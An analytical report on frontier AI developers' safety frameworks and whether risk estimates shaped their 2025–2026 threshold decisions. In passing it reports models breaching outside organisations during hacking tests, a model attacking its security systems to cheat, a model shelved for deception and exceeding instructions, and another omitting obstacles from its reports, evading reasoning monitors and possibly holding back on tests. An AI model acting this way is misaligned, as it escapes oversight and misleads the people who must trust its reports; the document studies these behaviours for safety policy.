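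In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, still used the existing Critical threshold for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, describes new safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) and reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and then to customers. The standard at each review is that the combined protections are "sufficient", which is again stated in words, without a number.

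### Anthropic: a strong argument

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, has four thresholds:

- **Known chemical and biological weapons:** the model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain such weapons, and to use them, with serious potential for catastrophic damage.
- **New chemical and biological weapons:** the model can replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.
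- **Misaligned systems in high-stakes settings:** the model has enough access and ability that it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.
- **Automated research:** the model can do the work of all Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably involve automation.

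None of the four covers cyberattacks, the area in which OpenAI first declared a model Critical.

The policy indicates severity once, where Anthropic limits new weapons to those that could cause events with consequences "comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19". Otherwise Anthropic uses "catastrophic" in its ordinary sense, with existential threats as one example, and explicitly declines to adopt a legal definition. According to the policy, Anthropic addresses California's figures in separate compliance documents.

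Likelihood again appears only in words. For known weapons, Anthropic recommends that any developer make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. This has the form of a limit on marginal risk, because it concerns an increase, but it includes no figure. Readers therefore can't tell whether a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% a year would count as significant.

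Anthropic's threshold for new weapons still comes closer to a derivation than most. Anthropic starts from a harm on the scale of COVID-19, identifies a shortage of perhaps a few hundred specialists as the main barrier, and sets the threshold where a model removes that barrier. This risk model has one step and no probabilities. To turn it into a number, Anthropic would have to estimate how many well-funded teams want such a weapon, how often they fail for lack of a specialist, and how often they would succeed with the model's help. Anthropic (2026) said it revised this threshold in May to "better track the threat model of concern", so thinking about the harm can change a threshold's wording even without a risk number.

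Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. Its website says they "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but the policy requires only an assessment of the risk that remains after safeguards, which need not be numeric. The policy also requires Anthropic to explain whether the benefits justify that risk. Even a fully numeric report would therefore estimate the risk without setting a limit to compare it with.

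At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must also approve the report if the decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors already pose similar risks. A high risk estimate would not by itself require the board's approval, whereas GovAI had suggested that companies notify the board when an estimate exceeds a limit.

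The blogger thezvi objects to this design in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* because Anthropic promises a good argument and then decides what counts as one. He was writing about version 3.0, from February, but the standard is unchanged. His complaint is fair for the known-weapons threshold, but a number would not fully answer it, because Anthropic would also produce the estimate to compare with that number.

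### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and others

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI's review from December 2025, quotes the operative parts of the other companies' documents.

Meta's framework works from harm to capability, as GovAI and SaferAI recommend, but gives no probabilities. It names catastrophic outcomes, describes threat scenarios that could lead to each one, and lists the abilities that would make a scenario possible. One outcome is the automated takeover of a large corporate network that follows best security practice. In the scenario, an AI does the whole job, for instance to demand a ransom, either much more cheaply than criminals can on the black market or much faster. The ability is solving complex hacking puzzles as reliably as a professional. Meta would stop development if it could not reduce the risk enough, but only if its model would "uniquely enable"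 the scenario. The rule might therefore not cover a model that only matched a competitor's.

xAI is the reverse case. It has a severity figure of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism, and it sets out five steps by which someone could make a biological or chemical weapon with AI. SaferAI calls this the only risk model published in any of the frameworks. But xAI removed the specific capability thresholds that had appeared in its draft, so the figure and the five steps have no threshold to support.

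Google DeepMind ties its thresholds to a "heightened risk of severe harm" but doesn't define "heightened risk" or "severe harm". It says it attaches no "explicit risk acceptance criteria" to its thresholds for misalignment (the danger that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend) because those thresholds are exploratory.

| Developer | Severity figure | Acceptable likelihood | Capability thresholds | Published link between harm and threshold |
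|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | "sufficiently minimize" | High and Critical in biology and chemistry, cyber, and AI self-improvement | A short description of the harm beside each threshold |
| OpenAI, Governance Framework | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion, in one incident | "acceptable levels" | Three tiers each for cyber, weapons and loss of control | None; OpenAI keeps its own written justification |
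| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | None, apart from the COVID-19 comparison for new weapons | Not "significantly more likely" | Four, none for cyber | The barrier that a model would remove, for new weapons |
| Google DeepMind* | None | "heightened risk", undefined | Mostly one critical level per danger | Reasons for the security level matched to each threshold |
| Meta* | None; outcomes described in words | "moderate" remaining risk, undefined | Abilities that enable a named scenario | Outcome, scenario and ability, without probabilities |
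| xAI* | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion | None | Removed from the final version | Five steps to a weapon, not tied to a threshold |
| Microsoft* and Amazon* | None noted by SaferAI | None | Neither states which misuse safeguards apply at which level | None; both retest models with safeguards in place |
| Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI* | No published framework | | | |

\* As SaferAI found them in its 2025 review.

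SaferAI had no Chinese framework to grade. The three Chinese companies in the last row had promised frameworks at the Seoul summit but had not published any. SaferAI adds that Alibaba and DeepSeek neither signed the commitments nor published a framework.

Two smaller companies come closest to rating likelihood. Cohere rates the likelihood and severity of various harms from "low" to "very high", and NVIDIA multiplies scores for likelihood, severity and observability. Neither ties its ratings to particular attack scenarios.

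### Numbers that measure something else

Some figures in the frameworks are easy to mistake for risk thresholds. Severity figures, such as xAI's 100 deaths, are incomplete as risk thresholds because they leave out the likelihood.

Other figures describe capability. OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement includes a model that, for several months, produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Anthropic's automated-research threshold includes a doubling of the rate of AI progress. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency together normally grow ninefold a year, Anthropic would look for growth of about 81-fold, or two ordinary years' growth in one. These thresholds are unusually precise, but neither company derives them from an amount of harm.

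OpenAI had a different reason for its lower self-improvement threshold, which a model reaches when it is like giving every researcher a capable mid-career assistant. OpenAI set this threshold early so that large investments in safety and security would be well under way before a model reached Critical. The need for enough warning is a good reason to set a threshold at a certain point, and a company can estimate how much it needs without a probability of catastrophe.

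Limits on how often a model answers harmful requests are thresholds for safeguards rather than for risk. SaferAI's example is a rule that attempts to get past a model's refusals must succeed less than 1% of the time. At a 1% success rate, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and after 300 attempts the chance is 95%. Real attempts are not independent, so the true figures could be higher or lower. The limit is also the same whether the model's answers would be useless or excellent to an attacker. It could serve as a KCI threshold in SaferAI's scheme only if a developer had first worked out what failure rate keeps the risk of harm within a set level.

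The same caution applies when developers describe likelihood in words. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, wants it to be "highly unlikely" that a malicious group could obtain a model's weights. That describes the chance of a theft, not the chance that the theft leads to deaths.

### What SaferAI's scores show

SaferAI graded the frameworks of Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI on 65 weighted criteria. It read only the frameworks, not the reports that companies publish with each model, and gave less credit for "may" than for "will". One researcher scored most of the criteria, another scored those on governance, and two more checked all the results. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice from any of the frameworks on each criterion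 would score 54%.

| What SaferAI looked for | Highest scores | Other scores |
|---|---|---|
| A limit on risk, with a process for setting it | Meta 22%, OpenAI 16%, xAI 13% | Below 10% |
| That limit stated as probability and severity | Meta, OpenAI and Magic 10% | No company has one |
| Capability thresholds in words (KRI) | Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta 50% | Google DeepMind 25% |
| Capability thresholds in numbers (KRI) | OpenAI, singled out for its self-improvement threshold | 8 of 12 at 10% or less |
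| Security requirements in words (KCI) | G42 90%, Google DeepMind and Meta 75% | OpenAI 10% |
| Misuse safeguards in words (KCI) | OpenAI 75%, Anthropic 50% | Meta 10% |
| Misuse safeguards in numbers (KCI) | None above 10% | |
| Reasons why each pair of thresholds keeps risk within the limit | Google DeepMind 50%, OpenAI and Meta 25% | Half at 10% or less |

Companies scored highest for describing their safeguards in words and lowest for quantifying harm. The last row is the closest to a test of the two-tier scheme. Google DeepMind earned its 50% by explaining why a model with a given capability would be dangerous enough, if stolen, to need a given level of security. But it scored only 10% for describing its risk limit, so it could hardly show that the risk stayed within that limit.

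SaferAI based these percentages on criteria from its own proposal, the framework by Campos and colleagues. Two of the proposal's writers, Siméon Campos and Henry Papadatos, also worked on the review. A company that thinks numeric limits are premature will therefore score badly. SaferAI calls its benchmark aspirational and discloses that it helped write G42's framework, which came third. It also graded whether a commitment exists, not how good it is, so a company could score well with a threshold that is far too lenient.

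Rankings also change with the criteria. AI Lab Watch, which considers more than the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while SaferAI scored Meta slightly higher. The absence of a probability is much firmer evidence than the scores, because anyone can check it by reading the documents.

SaferAI graded the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, before a rewrite replaced fixed safety levels with arguments. The newer version might score lower on paired thresholds because it specifies fewer safeguards in advance. Its likelihood standard would probably add little to its score.

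### Why developers give no number

Anthropic's main reason is that the field is too immature. It writes that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough. It accepts that companies may therefore disagree about what counts as a good assessment. Meta makes a milder version of this point when it hopes that its framework will encourage research on quantifying risks and benefits. The Frontier Model Forum wants to wait for reliable estimation methods.

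Uncertainty is a good reason not to base a release decision on a risk estimate. It is a weaker reason for not stating how much risk is acceptable, because a company can decide that without measuring anything. US nuclear regulators published goals for acceptable risk while ruling that risk estimates were too uncertain to use in licensing.

Anthropic also argues that one company cannot control the total risk. Its earlier policy promised to reduce the risk from its own models to acceptable levels whatever competitors did. It now thinks that if a careful company paused alone, the least careful ones could set the pace, which might make the world less safe. That is a serious objection to a binding limit on one company. But Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and the recommendations contain no figure either. It could recommend a limit on the total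 risk from all developers without promising to meet that limit alone.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company's third reason for the rewrite was that the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause. A numeric limit would not remove that incentive, since a developer can also understate a risk estimate.

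Weighing risks against benefits is also hard to reconcile with a fixed limit. Under Anthropic's policy, a larger benefit can justify a larger risk, so the acceptable risk may differ between models. A company could still publish how much extra risk it would accept for a given benefit, such as how much extra risk of an epidemic for faster medical research, but none of the frameworks quoted here does so.

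Developers may also have a legal motive, though the frameworks do not mention one. SaferAI points out that detailed commitments can expose a company to liability, and California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. If a company published a risk limit of 1% a year and then published an estimate of 4%, the state would already have most of the evidence it needed. Proving that a company had failed to "sufficiently minimize" a risk would be much harder.

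## When capability thresholds were reached or rewritten, did a risk estimate decide it?

A developer could use risk estimates to make decisions without publishing a limit on the likelihood of harm. Between May 2025 and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI declared that models had reached thresholds, rewrote thresholds and held models back. Judging by the companies' explanations, no estimate of the likelihood and severity of harm decided any of these cases. The companies mostly reacted to what a model could do or how it behaved in tests, and changed safeguards and release dates more often than thresholds.

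| Decision | Trigger | Risk estimate | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic activates its ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Anthropic could not rule out that the model had reached its weapons threshold | Not required by its policy | Safeguards |
| Anthropic adopts version 3.0 of its policy, February 2026 | Competition, immature science and the incentives in the old policy | Not among the reasons given | Thresholds and the rules attached to them |
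| OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra Critical for cyber, September 2026 | Hacking tests and expert assessments | None in the announcement | Safeguards, access and timetable |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Poor results on alignment tests | None reported | Release |
| OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra High for AI self-improvement, November 2026 | Tests on research and engineering tasks | Routes to harm, described in words | Monitoring and alignment checks |

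### Claude Opus 4 and a threshold that might have been crossed

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, it also turned on its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. They protect the model's weights against theft and make it harder to find universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's refusals on almost any subject. Anthropic's policy at the time required these safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this but, unlike with earlier models, could not rule it out.

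Anthropic added the safeguards without claiming that the danger had become intolerable. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company found "substantially increased risk" in parts of the process of acquiring a biological weapon, but concluded that the model's problems were not major new risks. It acted because its policy tied safeguards to capability and it was unsure how capable the model was. Acting on doubt makes sense, since a developer that waits for proof may already be selling a dangerous model.

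Later evidence about uplift did not change the threshold either. In the laboratory trial described earlier, novices with access to Opus 4 and other models were no more likely to finish the core tasks than people who only searched the internet. A developer whose threshold depended on an estimate of uplift might have considered raising it. Anthropic has kept its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons and the ASL-3 safeguards on its models. This was defensible, because the trial was small and newer models are stronger, but it is also what one would expect if the threshold was not based on an estimate.

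Google dealt with similar doubt by setting an early-warning threshold below its critical one. According to Newman and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the warning threshold for cyberattacks in March 2025. A model would reach the critical threshold if its help could cut the cost of a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more. Google thought a revised model might do so within months, so it sped up its work on safeguards. A developer can therefore leave itself a margin without calculating any risk.

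The factor of ten could be the start of a risk estimate. In the invented example, attackers who can afford 20 attempts a year could afford 200 if each cost a tenth as much. The yearly chance of a successful attack would rise from 2% to about 18%, even if each attempt were no more likely to succeed. But Google had not defined the "heightened risk" that its thresholds stand for, as SaferAI found, so nobody outside the company can tell why it chose ten rather than three or thirty.

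### Anthropic's version 3.0

Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to hold models back if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, weakened that commitment. As thezvi reads it, Anthropic now commits to holding back only if it is ahead of its competitors. It also replaced its safety levels with the "strong argument" standard described in the last section.

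Anthropic also dropped radiological and nuclear weapons and cyber operations from its list of dangers, along with checkpoints based on "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with the efficiency of training methods. It stopped checking whether models can act autonomously, because it now assumes that they can. Its stated reasons for the rewrite concerned competition, the state of the science and the incentives in the old policy, and included no new estimate that any of these dangers had shrunk.

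The removal of cyber operations is the hardest change to reconcile with a risk-based policy. thezvi guesses that Anthropic's models would by then have passed every test for it. If he is right, Anthropic stopped watching for an ability because its models already had it, although that is when the risk is greatest. Two months after the removal, Claude Mythos Preview became one of the first models to complete a full simulated attack on a corporate network. Version 3.4, adopted in July, still had no cyber threshold, and that summer Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during tests. Anthropic may have decided that safeguards outside the policy were enough. But if a risk limit had been guiding the policy, Anthropic should at least have responded to this evidence by publishing an explanation of why no threshold was needed.

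### Do Risk Reports tighten the link or loosen it?

Version 3.0 also introduced regular Risk Reports, and there is a good case that they bring risk estimates closer to Anthropic's decisions. The old policy concentrated on whether a model had reached a threshold. A Risk Report covers the threat models, the evidence, the safeguards and a review of past decisions, whether or not a model has just crossed a threshold. Anthropic also intends to be candid about the full risk from its models, even where competitors' models pose the same risk, which could expose the risk creep described earlier.

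The schedule may also help, because a single launch date puts less pressure on the people preparing an estimate that is due every three to six months. Anthropic must also explain what has changed since the last report when it releases a new model, and within 30 days of realising that an internal model requires such an explanation.

Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the rewrite at Anthropic, argues that the new policy still serves the purposes of the old one. thezvi summarises those purposes as forcing the company to build safeguards, trying out practices that others might adopt, and building a shared understanding of the risks. Risk Reports serve the last purpose better than a safety level did, because a level shows which safeguards apply but gives little idea of how much danger remains.

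The case against the reports is that a bad one doesn't require any action. thezvi points out that version 3.0 has no gate that a model must pass before release. For outsiders, the point of the old levels was to make Anthropic apply the safeguards even when they proved expensive, or admit that it hadn't. He also thinks a report every three to six months is slow when new models appear about every two months.

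Outside review could make up for some of this, but Anthropic requires it only in certain circumstances. Karnofsky says this is because such reviews are experimental and the stakes are high. thezvi replies that a review should be easy to carry out if it cannot stop a release. He is probably right about the reports as they stand, but an unfavourable public review would still embarrass the company, which is presumably part of why the stakes are high.

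The loosening looks like the bigger change. Under the old policy, doubt about a single threshold led Anthropic to add costly safeguards in May 2025. Anthropic has not attributed any comparable decision covered here to a Risk Report. In May 2026, it reworded its threshold for new weapons, but the change concerned how the harm would happen, not how likely it is. More recently, it delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch, relays Anthropic's statement that it made this decision independently of any safety incidents.

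Risk Reports would constrain Anthropic more if it stated in advance which findings would make it lower a threshold or withhold a model.

### GPT-6 Astra becomes Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had Critical cyber abilities, the top level of its scale. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of test results and expert assessments. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and compared the decision with its preparations in June 2025, when its models were approaching the High threshold for biology.

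On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in its training data, OpenAI built a new version from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did much better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unreported flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened browser's protections to run commands on the underlying computer, and it took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

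All this evidence concerns what Astra can do. Neither announcement gives a probability of attack or an estimate of damage. The dollar amounts in OpenAI's two published definitions of severe harm differ by a factor of at least 100, and Astra would have met the Critical description under either. The risk figure was decorative in the sense used here, because changing it would not have changed the decision.

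The threshold itself clearly had an effect. OpenAI's *Safety Overview*, published at Astra's launch, says the company strengthened its protections "accordingly". OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and let only a small group of testers use its strongest hacking abilities. The Next Web put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI also did not redefine Critical to avoid these burdens. The definition had the same wording on 1 September as on 7 August, although OpenAI had announced in between that it was rewriting the whole framework.

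OpenAI then had to decide whether the safeguards were good enough, and a risk estimate would have been useful for that. Most of its published evidence compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. On a set of attempts to get forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%, so the share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%, a factor of almost five. If other protections are equal, misuse risk fell only if a request that gets through to Astra is less than about five times as dangerous as one that gets through to Sol. That may well be true for simple crimes, but it may not be for attacks on systems that Sol could not break into at all, and OpenAI published no estimate for either. It also restricted access and added monitoring, which make misuse less likely, but it did not say by how much.

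### Evidence from an incident below the threshold

The break-in at Hugging Face during a hacking evaluation in July is a harder test of whether evidence about risk can change a threshold. OpenAI says that Astra was not involved and that it is the first model the company has rated Critical. Models that had not been rated Critical therefore caused real harm outside the company, though on a far smaller scale than OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

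OpenAI responded by changing its safeguards and tests, not by lowering the threshold. It stopped certain training for two weeks, isolated its training systems more strictly, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It also built a test in which a model facing very hard hacking tasks could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

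OpenAI's choice is reasonable if the incident happened because of how the models behaved and how weakly they were contained, rather than because the threshold was in the wrong place. The company believes that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in, so the failure was in the protection around internal tests. But OpenAI's capability thresholds don't account for how models behave. Sol was a less capable hacker than Astra but more likely to attack something it shouldn't. A risk model would include both capability and behaviour, while a capability threshold ranks Astra as the more dangerous model.

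### GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 Astra

Four weeks after rating Astra Critical, OpenAI held back its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of how the new model behaved. The company confirmed on 28 September that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it had done badly on alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions to finish a task.

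This decision comes closest to using a risk threshold directly. OpenAI did not release the model because it judged, from the model's behaviour, that harm was too likely. No capability threshold would have produced that result, since Astra was already at the top of the cyber scale and OpenAI had released it. But OpenAI published no probability with its judgement, and the reports of the decision give no score that GPT-6.1 Astra would have had to reach.

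In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the system card (the safety document published with the model), quotes OpenAI as finding that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. GPT-6.2 Astra may have cleared a bar that GPT-6.1 missed by a long way, or the bar may have moved. Outsiders can't tell which without a published bar.

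Jackson credits OpenAI for deciding to shelve GPT-6.1 but objects that a private company should not make that decision. Newman and colleagues made the same argument more than a year earlier, noting that food and drug makers do not get the final word on whether their own products are safe. Under OpenAI's current process, its Safety Advisory Group may review a decision and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee it, but both groups are part of OpenAI or its parent foundation.

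GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI released to the public after rating it High for AI self-improvement. The company based the rating on tests such as finding the cause of failed research experiments and speeding up the training of a small language model. It described how such a model could do harm, for example by corrupting research that later safety decisions rely on, and it increased its monitoring. OpenAI again did not need to estimate a probability, because the High threshold describes what a model can do.

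OpenAI is beginning to prepare for a model that crosses the Critical threshold in biology. It is developing four representative scenarios for detailed analysis, to inform its threat modelling and safeguards. This is the start of a risk model, and more than OpenAI published before Astra's cyber rating. As described, though, the scenarios will help OpenAI decide how to respond to a Critical model rather than where to set the threshold.

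The biology tests also weaken a common argument for basing decisions on capability, that developers can measure it reliably. In OpenAI's own results, GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse on the tests for the High level and slightly better on those for Critical. Of the outside evaluators, Sequitur Research found large improvements, while SecureBio found some gains and some losses. Two leading experts thought the model weak at coming up with threats. Mowshowitz's best guess is that the model recognised the tests and held back. If models increasingly recognise tests, capability estimates will need wide margins too, and their advantage over risk estimates will shrink.

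### Limits tied to perplexity

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposes an industry-wide limit that would not depend on knowing which abilities are dangerous. He argues that developers should agree on limits based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token in a text it has not seen. Lower is better. He reports that the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began producing major results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the model at 0.76 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens, compared with almost three for GPT-3.5.

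Pachocki argues that important abilities appear unexpectedly as perplexity falls. Nobody knew beforehand that strong mathematical ability would appear at a perplexity of around 0.76. He expects more such abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know what they will be or whether anyone is testing for them. He proposes that developers promise not to cross an agreed limit until they reach a concrete milestone showing that they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He suggests a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning.

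This is a serious challenge to deriving thresholds from risk, because the method described earlier starts from a known harm and works back to the ability that would cause it. It can't produce a threshold for an ability that nobody has thought of. A general measure such as perplexity would still register the change, but it is even further from harm than a capability threshold is. A perplexity of 0.70 has no known relationship to deaths or damage, so no calculation could show that the limit is in the right place.

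A perplexity limit would also miss some of the ways models become dangerous. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity, so a developer could stay within the limit and still release a much more dangerous model. Scores are also hard to compare because developers use different test texts. OpenAI's figures come from predicting its own internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them, according to InfoCom. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief also doubts that different labs' scores are directly comparable, and that Pachocki proposed neither a first limit nor a date.

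Other outside reactions were more favorable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several. He quotes a METR employee who is unsure that perplexity is the right measure for controlling the pace of development, but thinks it is much better than measuring computing power, because much recent progress comes from using computing power more efficiently. That comparison seems right. A perplexity limit would work like an improved compute threshold, useful for deciding when to look closely at a model but not for showing what is wrong with it.

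### Limits tied first to monitoring

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, turned the idea into a company proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. They want industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. The limits could rise as safeguards improve and people become more capable, but developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before crossing each one. Anews reports that the limits would be based on perplexity and other evaluations, and that the test for passing the first would be whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

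OpenAI has a specific reason to start with monitoring. It found that models become harder to monitor as they become more capable, and GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, was better at evading monitors in some tests. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to want shared limits. In September it stopped training and testing its strongest models while it improved their safety and security, and it says it lost ground as a result to competitors who might not have been applying similar standards.

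Neither OpenAI's proposal nor Pachocki's essay is based on a risk number. In SaferAI's terms, perplexity would be the key risk indicator and monitoring quality would be the key control indicator. The proposal sets no limit on risk to connect the two, so developers would have to agree in some other way on what counts as "sufficient" monitoring.

The missing number would matter as soon as anyone tried to write the standard. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of a model's attempts to do something unauthorised and seriously harmful. If the model makes 10 such attempts a year, there is about a 10% chance that at least one gets through, and if it makes 1,000, at least one almost certainly will. Whether 99% is good enough depends on how often the model tries, how much harm one success would do, and how much of that harm people are prepared to accept. Nobody has good estimates of the first two for future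 models, which is a fair reason to begin with a monitoring test that researchers can run now. How much harm to accept is a choice, and Altman and Brockman think that society should decide how far AI may surpass people, but they leave open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments would have.
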